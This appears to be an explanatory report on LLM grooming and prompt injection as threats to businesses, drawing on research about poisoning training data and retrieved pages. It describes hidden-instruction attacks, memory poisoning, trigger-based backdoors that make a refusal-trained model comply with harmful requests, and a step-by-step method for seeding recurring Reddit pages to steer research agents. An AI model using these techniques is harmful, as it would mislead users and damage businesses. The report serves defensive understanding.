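# LLM grooming and prompt manipulation as threats to businesses that use large language models

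## What LLM grooming and prompt manipulation are, and how they differ

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude run on such models. Businesses use them to answer customers, compare suppliers, summarise email, screen job applicants and carry out small tasks such as placing orders. In each case the model works on text that somebody else wrote, which gives outsiders two ways to interfere. LLM grooming means planting claims where a model will learn from them or look them up, so that it later repeats them. Prompt manipulation means giving a deployed model text that it follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the company that runs it or the person who uses it.

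LLM grooming and prompt manipulation exploit different parts of a language model system, although news coverage tends to conflate them and an attacker can attempt both with a single web page. Knowing how a model produces an answer helps to distinguish them.

### Where a model's answers come from

Most of what a model can state about the world comes from pretraining. The developer collects text, largely from the web, and has the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make later predictions slightly better. The weights don't record which page each piece of information came from, so nobody can look up a bad page afterwards and delete its influence.

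Crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages, gather much of this text. Common Crawl is a large public archive of crawled pages. It releases roughly 2 billion items each month, and many developers build on these releases, particularly those outside the leading labs, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's research lab DFRLab. A page in Common Crawl may still never reach a model. Meta, for example, removes duplicates, filters the text and scores its quality before training.

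Next, the developer fine-tunes the raw model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples and ratings. This is how it learns to act as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. A business can also fine-tune a model on its manuals or old support conversations, and those files then become training data too.

After that the weights stay fixed until the developer issues a new version. The large Llama model that DFRLab tested has a cutoff of December 2023, so its weights hold nothing about 2024. Anything newer or private to a company has to be supplied in the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant whether a kettle is still under guarantee. The context might include the shop's instructions to the assistant (usually invisible to the customer), the question, the conversation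 so far, notes the assistant stored in earlier sessions, and the guarantee terms the software has just fetched.

That fetching step is called retrieval, and the whole arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes how it typically works. Software turns each document and the question into lists of numbers that roughly capture their meaning. It adds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's to the context, which the model uses to write its answer. Inside a company, the documents are usually a fixed set that few people can edit.

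Assistants that search the open web have no such restriction. An agent is a model that takes actions with tools, such as searching or sending email. A deep-research agent splits one question into many searches, sometimes dozens, and writes a report with citations from whatever pages it finds. Some of those pages will be user-generated content, such as Reddit threads, reviews and wikis.

Claims from the model's weights and claims from a page the software has just fetched look much the same to the reader, although the fetched ones may come with a link.

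### One stream of text

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's context as a single stream of tokens in which the operator's instructions, the user's question, the retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning follow one another. Developers insert labels to mark whether each part comes from the operator, the user or a tool. The labels also indicate which instructions take priority. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The first version of those rules, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat any instruction inside quoted text, attached files or tool outputs as information and not as an order.

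Developers train models to respect this ranking, but no mechanism enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C, explains this gap by comparing it with an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. For nearly thirty years, attackers have typed fragments of SQL into ordinary web forms and had the database execute them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which settle in advance which part of a request is command and which part is data. The database engine then never runs the data, whatever it contains.

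Language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C writes that under the hood "there is only ever 'next token'", and that every current remedy tries to add that distinction on top. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that a stranger can steer into using its powers, and thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

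Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can override its role label in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which label each passage had. They then ran the classifier on an ordinary conversation about gardening, all of which they had labelled as user text. The classifier scored passages in the style of a model's private reasoning as 85% reasoning and only 2% user text.

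Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the classifier found the least to 70% where it found the most. Ye and colleagues also argue that when models do resist attacks, it is largely because they have memorised familiar ones. If they are right, a good score on a test of known attacks is little evidence that a model will resist a new one.

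### What "LLM grooming" covers

The American Sunlight Project (ASP), a Washington organisation that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The term describes a technique ASP attributed to Pravda, a network of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in enormous volume. The sites had no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. ASP concluded that they were most likely intended for search crawlers and the scrapers that collect training text, rather than for people. It is disputed whether the network has succeeded.

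ASP's researchers distinguish LLM grooming from search engine optimization, which website owners have practised since the 1990s, by its "malign intent". That distinction is hard to apply in commerce. Marketers now also use generative engine optimization (GEO), shaping web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. A manufacturer can do this by publishing an accurate, well-organised specification sheet or by inventing customer reviews. Since nobody can determine intent from a page, a business will usually do better to ask whether the claim is false and whether its source is disguised.

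Grooming also resembles data poisoning, the general term for corrupting the data a model learns from. ASP's researchers thought grooming was similar but more covert. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which questions whether grooming explains much of what chatbots get wrong, classes it as a form of data poisoning. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more sharply. It says a poisoner needs a way to write into the victim's training data, while a groomer only publishes text, which ordinary crawling and searching then deliver. The broader usage, which treats grooming of training data as one kind of data poisoning, is more convenient, but Shi and colleagues are right that grooming takes few resources because it doesn't require that access.

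People also disagree about what "grooming" covers. ASP's report dealt mainly with training data, and a threat report by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), likewise describes the Pravda operation as a suspected effort to influence training data. Eight days after ASP's report, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) widened the idea, writing in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the Pravda network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. By July, Freuden, whose research at ASP had coined the term, was also using it more broadly. In *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods*, Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025) defined grooming by its aim of "manipulating LLM outputs", by whatever route. The two OpenAI models they tested were especially prone to repeat planted material when they searched the web live.

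*LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) distinguishes two senses of the term. The restricted sense is the contamination of training data before a model's release, while the broader sense also includes retrieval and malicious prompts after release.

In this report, "LLM grooming" covers training data and retrieval but not malicious prompts. It includes retrieval because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the same planted article can mislead a model through search today and be collected in the next training crawl. Malicious prompts need no false claim, and companies defend against them by different means, so a term that covered both a forged press release and an instruction hidden in an email would not help anyone decide what to do about either.

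### What "prompt manipulation" covers

A prompt is the text that someone gives a model. "Prompt manipulation" has no settled meaning in the literature. In *Manipulating Prompts and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LLM*, for example, it means a service provider secretly altering what the user typed. In this report, it covers any way of getting a deployed model to follow instructions that its operator or user did not intend. Security specialists mostly use the term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, and classify injections by where the text enters.

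In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the injected text into the chat. For example, a customer might type a message that gets a shop's chatbot to approve a refund the shop's rules forbid. Jailbreaking, which means getting a model to drop its safety rules, overlaps with direct prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's text imitates something with more authority, such as the operator's instructions.

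In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't interact with the system directly but puts instructions in a web page, an email, a file or a link that the model processes for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden instructions to approve the application, so the recruiter sees an ordinary CV with a good score.

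Memory poisoning is a lasting variant in which the attacker gets an assistant to save an instruction or claim to its memory. The saved text then affects later conversations unrelated to the page or link it came from.

### A test for telling them apart

If an attack would still work through its claims alone after every instruction meant for the model was removed from the planted text, it is usually grooming; otherwise, it is usually prompt manipulation.

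In a hypothetical case of LLM grooming, a buyer at a water company asks an assistant whether to shortlist a supplier called Ostrel Valves. Someone has published a page that looks like trade news and falsely states that Ostrel lost its safety certificate in the spring. The page contains no instructions to the assistant, so there are none to remove. The assistant finds the page, treats it as evidence and reports the lost certificate, perhaps with a link.

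Now suppose the assistant finds a different page, which lists Ostrel's products accurately but also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to leave Ostrel off any shortlist. This hidden instruction is an example of prompt manipulation. Without it, the page would contain only the accurate list, and Ostrel would keep its place.

Ye and colleagues describe the label on tool output as marking content that "should be incorporated, but never obeyed". If someone found a perfect way to separate instructions from data, the hidden line of white lettering would fail because it relies on the model obeying it. The false news story about the certificate would still work because the model only has to incorporate it.

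Some examples are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues simulated adding a twelve-word plug for a fictitious Mexican restaurant to the end of a Reddit search result, and a research agent then recommended the restaurant. The plug told people to choose the restaurant, but it counts as grooming because that instruction was addressed to diners, as in any advertisement, and the same praise written as a statement would probably have had the same effect.

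Shi and colleagues describe a cookie banner that looks normal to a person but contains, in the image's transparency data, a string stating that all cookies are strictly necessary. They call the string "instruction-like", but it is a false claim that can mislead a model without giving it a command. Hidden text alone is therefore not enough to make an attack prompt manipulation.

The test can err in the opposite direction with stored memories. A note that a company prefers a certain supplier reads like a claim, but if the assistant saved it only because of a hidden command, removing that command ends the attack. A page may also combine a false story with an order to cite it, in which case the defender has both problems.

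### The two threats compared

The table below has two columns for grooming because planted text absorbed into a model's weights during training differs considerably from planted text on a web page in how long it lasts and who can deal with it.

| | Grooming of training data | Grooming of retrieved sources | Prompt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it corrupts | The model's weights, and so what it "knows" | The documents the model reads for a given question | The model's handling of whose instructions count |
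| Who can do it | Anyone who can publish text that crawlers collect and filters let through | Anyone who can write on a page that the model tends to retrieve | Any user of the chat (direct), or anyone who can get a page, email, file or link in front of the model (indirect) |
| How long it lasts | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | As long as the text stays up and searches return it | Often one conversation, but longer if the text stays in place or enters the assistant's memory |
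| How it shows itself | A confident false answer, often without a source | A false answer, often with a link to the planted page | An answer or action that nobody asked for, such as a leak, a skipped check or a slanted summary |
| Who can repair it | The model's developer | The search or assistant provider, the website's moderators, or the business itself for its own files | The company that built the application can limit the damage, but nobody can yet remove the weakness |

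These attacks don't require inside access. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attacker who knows very little about how developers assemble training data and uses browser-automation software to post comments across many third-party sites for crawlers to collect. Attacking retrieval involves less waiting. In the attack Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker needs an ordinary account on a public platform and uses a search engine to see which pages keep appearing for a topic.

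Sources disagree more about how long groomed training data does harm. DFRLab's researchers hold that a provider can block an offending website when the model answers, but can remove text from the weights only through a full and very expensive retrain. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) argues that the most worrying groomed behaviours are not necessarily stable, because models update and guardrails improve. These positions are largely compatible. Removing the text from the weights may well require retraining, but developers replace their models often, and in the meantime they can train or filter away a particular bad answer once they know about it. A business that only uses the model can do neither, but it can switch to another model, supply better documents in the context, or wait.

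### Three positions a business can be in

What a company can see and change depends on its relationship to the model, and one company can have several. A regional hotel group, for example, relies on AI answers when its finance team asks a research agent to compare payment providers. It offers an AI system to others through the chatbot on its booking page. AI systems also describe it to customers, whether or not it wants them to, when travellers ask ChatGPT or Gemini for its phone number.

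The finance team is exposed to both threats when it relies on AI answers. A groomed page can put a bad provider at the top of a comparison, and an instruction hidden in an email can make an employee's assistant do anything it has permission to do. The team sees the answer, and perhaps the links, but not the training data or why a search returned one page over another. But it decides which tool to use, what that tool may open or send, and whether a person checks the result before money moves.

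The group has far more control over the booking chatbot, and an aggrieved customer will blame the group first. It writes the chatbot's instructions, chooses the documents and keeps the logs, but it does not control the licensed model's weights. Guests can try direct prompt injection at any time. Planted text can also come in through files guests upload, or through the group's document store if somebody has connected it to public reviews.

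When outside assistants describe the hotels, the group has no logs to check, no settings to change, and often no contract with the company that runs the model. It may learn of a false phone number only when a guest who called it complains. Grooming is the main danger here, and it is much greater for a small group. Researchers call a topic with little reliable material a data void, because whoever publishes on it supplies the answer. An international chain has thousands of independent pages about it to outweigh a false one, while a group with six hotels may have a few dozen, most of them out of date.

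## How planted text gets into a model's training data

Suppose someone invents a story about bedbugs at one of those six hotels and wants future models to learn it. They can publish it in minutes, but then a crawler has to find and copy the page, the text has to pass a developer's filters, and the model has to learn the claim well enough to repeat it after further training. Most planted text fails at one of these steps, usually for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

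### Crawling and archiving

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, copies only part of the web. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the August release covers 33.1 million registered domains, with an average of about 65 pages from each. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the archive as a sample that generally takes a random subset of a site's pages. According to Common Crawl, CCBot prioritizes addresses close to the core of the web's network of links, so a page on a new site that nobody links to is initially unlikely to be copied.

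Site owners can improve those odds with a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages crawlers should skip and can link to a sitemap, a list of the site's pages. CCBot follows the restrictions and uses the sitemap. DFRLab thinks this partly explains how the Pravda network got into the archive, because the network's sites allow crawlers and provide a full list of links. Common Crawl held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 by November 2025.

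Even if all 40,000 had been in a single monthly release, they would have made up only about 0.002% of it. DFRLab nevertheless expects them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text.

A website's design can accidentally keep its text out of training data. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites pass off state media as independent news. Many of its pages load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. CCBot doesn't run JavaScript, so it archived those pages without their articles. DFRLab found no article text in any of the pages it spot-checked.

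Meanwhile, more reputable publishers are barring AI crawlers from their sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared robots.txt files and found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of sites known for misinformation. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

The effect is visible in FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered text from Common Crawl. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted its pages from state-owned or state-funded media. In English, these made up 0.19% of all pages in 2025, but 93% of them came from outlets under government editorial control, up from 39% in 2013. (An older classification of the outlets puts the 2025 figure at 82%.) The sharpest rise began in late 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold,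 a drop Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out of crawling. State media of all kinds make up a much larger share in small languages, including 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages.

A company that blocks AI crawlers from its own website may be making the same trade-off on a smaller scale, because blocking keeps the company's account of itself out of the archive while other people's accounts of it remain.

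### Extraction, deduplication and filtering

Before training, developers extract the readable text from each archived page and remove duplicates. They use simple rules to discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, keep only the languages they want, and score the remaining pages for quality. Some also block particular domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of an open multilingual model blocked the Pravda network.

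Deduplication can leave multiple copies of a page in the training data. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online can enter the collection repeatedly. Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Removing duplicates across all the crawls would have left 58 million.

Early research on this kind of attack focused on sources that attackers already knew developers would use. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could edit Wikipedia or buy expired domains that published datasets still linked to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the earlier paper's estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of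 Wikipedia's text. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training collection, and Carlini and colleagues did not track planted text through a developer's filters.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026 by Victoria Graf and colleagues, tracks whether automated comments survive the process that turns web pages into training data. They simulated the attack to avoid harming real sites. They took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, looked for comment sections, replaced the comments they found with short planted questions and answers, and ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3. The table below applies their survival rates to a million crawled pages.

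| Stage | Pages still carrying the planted comment | Share that passed this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 34,000 | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 24,400 | 71.9% |
| Page passes simple rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 7,000 | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 2,800 | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality score | 1,300 | 47.1% |

The largest loss comes at the start, because few pages have comment sections. Filtering then removes about 24 in 25 of the comments, mostly through the simple rules and the language filter. The remaining comments amount to 0.13% of all crawled pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

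These filters score the whole page and don't check whether its claims are true, so a false comment is more likely to pass if it appears under a well-written article. Ordinary comments passed the filters at a rate of 7.2% and planted ones at 5.5%, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. They also had a model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds to raise the pass rate, but it did not improve significantly, which is consistent with the host page mattering more than the comment.

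The 0.13% figure could be too high for several reasons. Graf and colleagues counted any page with a recognisable comment system, but in their breakdown by platform, fewer than a quarter of these pages let people post without an account. Spam protection, which can't be seen in an archived page, would block some of the remaining comments. The calculation also starts from pages CCBot has already copied, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after a comment is posted. The leading laboratories also have their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter than the one open pipeline tested.

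Attackers could not use advertisements to plant text. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because advertisements too load only when a browser runs the page's code.

### What a trained model can recall

People outside an AI lab usually cannot read its training data, so researchers look for traces of that data in what the model writes. DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned, so it continues whatever text it receives. DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest.

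It did so for one article, almost word for word. The article, published in January 2023 by the Russian state broadcaster RT, repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.

DFRLab also tried material from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, but the model reproduced none of it. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages of the operation's "Reliable Russian News" site during 2023, so DFRLab takes the result as evidence that archived pages don't necessarily end up in the training data. That is true, but the test doesn't show whether Meta filtered those pages out or the model trained on them without memorising the wording. The model did reproduce RT text, but that text may have reached Meta through copies elsewhere on the web.

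The finding closest to ordinary business concerns press releases. Glassbridge sites also carry paid releases in the plain page, where CCBot can read them. Given only the name of a company from one of these releases, the model reliably produced its telephone number and web address. DFRLab doesn't suggest that the details were wrong, but if a paid release can put a correct number into a model's weights, it could presumably put a false one there too.

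The audit shows that Pravda articles are in the archive, but not that any model was trained on them, because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. DFRLab also puts Llama 3.1 about two generations behind the leading systems, and no completion test can produce a full list of a model's training data.

### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab also cites the often-quoted claim that as few as 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of even very large models. That claim is broader than what the underlying experiment showed, which was run by Souly and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

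The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. Behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present is called a backdoor.

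The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In these experiments, success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data.

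The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, or about one token in every 620,000.

This doesn't mean that 250 web pages can change what a model states about a company, such as by planting the false report that Ostrel Valves, the invented supplier, lost its safety certificate. The poisoned models behaved normally without the secret trigger phrase, which a buyer asking about Ostrel would never type. The trigger was also an arbitrary string with almost no other meaning in the training text, so 250 documents can determine what the model writes after it. Ostrel's name already appears in catalogues, trade directories and old news stories, which the false report would have to outweigh. The false report would also have to affect more than a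 single crude reaction like gibberish, because it would need to show up in answers to questions that nobody anticipated, in words that appear in none of the planted pages.

Anthropic describes the study as a test of simple, low-stakes backdoors and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It adds that attackers struggle to get a particular page into the training data, not to produce enough documents, and that an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make that page longer.

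Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives fine-tuning into an assistant, but later work suggests that some backdoors do. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted only in pretraining text survived later training on clean data, more strongly in larger models.

### Planting a belief

Brand preferences behave differently, at least in small models. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included planted comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a sentence praising the favoured brand a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training tokens, the share rose from 52.5% to 63.7% in the largest model. That dose is roughly 520,000 tokens, slightly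 more text than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

Then they fine-tuned the models on ordinary assistant conversations with nothing planted in them. The advantage in the largest model shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues saw the opposite with their backdoor. A likely reason is that ordinary conversations change how a model answers everyday questions but never contain a backdoor's secret trigger, so they don't train away the hidden response. It would be rash to assume that either trend holds for commercial models hundreds of times larger.

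Some developers now have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them, and false claims survive this step more often than gibberish does. When Graf and colleagues tried it, the planted claim about a brand survived in 65.3% of documents and the gibberish in 1.2%.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, come closest to measuring how many documents it takes to implant a false belief in a model. They invented false facts, had a model write thousands of varied documents that treated each one as true, and trained Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized Meta model, on the results. A false fact typically began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The trained model used plausible false facts in related tasks and defended them when a second model argued against them. It tended to abandon absurd ones, such as a new law of gravity, when questioned.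 The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had little effect, but varying the documents helped the model apply the fact more widely.

A lost safety certificate is a very plausible false fact, which puts Ostrel at greater risk. But Slocum and colleagues added their documents after the model's main training and mixed in only one ordinary web page for each planted document. In pretraining, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others. Their figures show that a model can absorb a false fact from a few thousand documents, but not that a few thousand pages on the open web would be enough.

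The best evidence that mass-published text reaches commercial models comes from research on Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection, closely matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Commercial models could complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive phrases from such text. When Waight and colleagues further trained an older Llama model on as few as 6,400 of these documents, nearly 80% of its Chinese-language answers about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Few businesses have an enemy that controls a national press, but filling a data void takes far less text.

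### Fine-tuning on text that outsiders wrote

A business that fine-tunes a model runs a small training pipeline, usually without the filters. The hotel group might train its booking assistant on reviews scraped from travel sites, or on old support conversations in which customers wrote half the text. An attacker then doesn't have to get past a crawler that samples the web. A few hundred planted reviews could make up a noticeable part of the training set, and no later round of training follows to weaken their effect.

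Adding more clean data does little to weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples that taught it to comply whenever a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success, which again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests, so a company that checked its assistant with ordinary questions would not have noticed the attack.

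Some attacks of this kind need no secret phrase. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which about 100 poisoned examples made T5, an older Google model, treat words the attacker chose as negative. If a retailer had trained that model to sort product reviews, the attacker could have chosen a rival's brand name. It is less clear how easily an attacker could get such examples into a real company's files, and Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this less than the poisoning of web data.

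Fine-tuning software commonly has a setting that trains a model only on the assistant's replies, which offers some protection when the training data is support conversations. Slocum and colleagues also implanted false facts through invented chats, and this worked less well with that setting than when the model trained on both sides of the chat. A hotel group that trains only on what its staff wrote therefore excludes most customer claims, but not those an employee repeated. The setting doesn't help with scraped reviews, which have no trusted part to select.

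The business has an advantage over the developer of the original model because it chose the files and can record where each batch came from. If a batch turns out to be bad, the business can fine-tune the original model again without that batch, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a new pretraining run.

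## How planted text gets into the pages a model retrieves

Whoever invented the bedbug story about the hotel group can put it on a page that an AI search tool fetches when a traveller asks about the hotels. The story then reaches the traveller through the model's context, without any change to the model's weights.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose the traveller asks whether one of the six hotels is clean. The tool rewrites the question as one or more search queries, perhaps the hotel's name followed by "reviews". A search engine returns candidate pages, and a ranking program sorts them by relevance and apparent credibility. The model then writes an answer from passages in the pages that remain, usually with links. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual design, although providers reveal little about how they choose sources.

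A planted claim can fail to reach the answer at any of these steps. The search engine may not return its page, or may rank it too low for the model to read. The tool may pass on only the snippet, the short summary under a search result, when the claim is further down the page. The model may also link to the page without repeating the claim. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) calls a page "cited" when the answer contains both its claim and its link, "used" when only the claim appears and "listed" when only the link does.

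The attacker controls none of this machinery, only where to publish, what to write and which questions to aim at.

### Faster, cheaper and easier to undo

In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours Gemini, Google's AI search summaries and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

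Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese marketing vendor $14 for the same service and gave it an invented research topic. The vendor had put up 13 posts on five public platforms 28 minutes later. An hour after that, Doubao, a Chinese AI search tool, cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up terms. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services work. When Liu and colleagues published articles themselves, the tools that picked them up took between one day and more than five days to do so. Text planted for training, by contrast, has no effect until a developer releases a new model.

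The damage is also quicker to undo. When Gizmodo checked, Google's summary no longer named any hot-dog champion, and ChatGPT, when pressed, dismissed the claim as coming from a single misleading source. Gizmodo later reported that Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, and that offending sites can rank lower or disappear from results. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google told reporters that the wording only clarifies rules it already enforced.

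A deleted page can keep appearing in a chatbot's answers for days. Liu and colleagues took down all their test articles after 11 days and kept querying the chatbots for four more days. Citations fell, but on the last day Doubao was still citing deleted material on one topic, probably from stored copies or an index that had not been updated. A business usually owns neither the page nor the search index, so it has to persuade someone else to act. Publicity from the BBC helped get Germain's claim removed, but a false story about a regional hotel would not get that publicity.

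### Pages that keep coming back

Zhang and colleagues found that deep-research agents' searches keep returning the same few pages, some of which anyone can write on. An attacker can't know in advance which searches an agent will run, which should make it harder to target than a simple search tool, but the repeated pages reduce that protection.

Researchers put 176 questions through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The questions fell into 11 topic clusters, such as cancelling a broadband contract, choosing antivirus software and finding a Mexican restaurant near Austin. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved led to user-generated content, and more than half of those were from Reddit.

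To measure how often one page comes back, Zhang and colleagues define its recurrence, ρ. For a page u and a cluster of n related questions:

ρ(u) = (1/n) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

The sum runs over every question q in the cluster. R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for that question, and the bracketed term is 1 if u is among them and 0 if it isn't. A Reddit thread that the agent retrieves for 12 of 16 questions has a recurrence of 0.75. In the tests, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for 11 different questions comparing products. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 clusters contained a user-generated page that it retrieved for more than one question. Recurrence measures only how often the agent retrieves a page, and the agent may never use a page it retrieves every time.

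The attacker first searches for typical questions on a topic and notes which editable pages keep appearing in the results. They then write a short passage that would suit any question on that topic and post it on those pages as a comment or an edit. They don't need to know what any customer will ask or which model will answer.

Zhang and colleagues placed software between each agent and its search engine, and posted nothing on the real web. The software added the planted text only when the agent's own search had returned the chosen page. In the main test, it added about 13 words promoting an invented product, service or place to a snippet of about 25 words. The table gives the results for one altered page per topic.

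| Agent | Altered text came back to the agent | Report cited the altered page | Report named the invented entity | Named it, among runs where the text came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The detailed results show that the 38–51% in the last column is the share of reports that named the invented entity when the altered text had reached the agent. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes it as the share of reports that cite the planted text. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the entity. Altering three pages per topic raised that to 33–46%.

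In the test with whole Reddit threads, Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic, which came to between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The headline figure of 30–53% again counts only runs where the agents retrieved the altered text. Across all runs, the figure was 18–31%.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 customers

No report named the invented entity unless the altered text had come back. If E stands for the text coming back and M for the report mentioning the entity, then:

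Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M given E]

Suppose 1,000 customers ask an agent like STORM about one product category, and somebody has altered the user-generated page the agent retrieves most often. The planted text reaches the agent for 762 customers (Pr[E] = 0.762), and about 370 of them get a report that names the invented product (Pr[M given E] = 0.486). Applying the 48.6% rate to all 1,000 customers would give 486, which is too high because that rate covers only cases where the planted text reaches the agent.

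Those rates are averages over very different topics. When the planted text was retrieved, STORM always named an invented roadside assistance service but never named an invented cryptocurrency. For product comparisons its rate was 18.2%, which would cut the 370 customers to about 139 if the page were retrieved just as often. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a breakdown service blends into a discussion of alternatives to the big motoring clubs, while the model is more cautious about an unknown coin. In the cluster on weight-loss supplements, the altered text was never retrieved.

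The figure of 370 customers also depends on one comment on one page. If a moderator deletes the comment, the figure falls towards zero as the search index updates.

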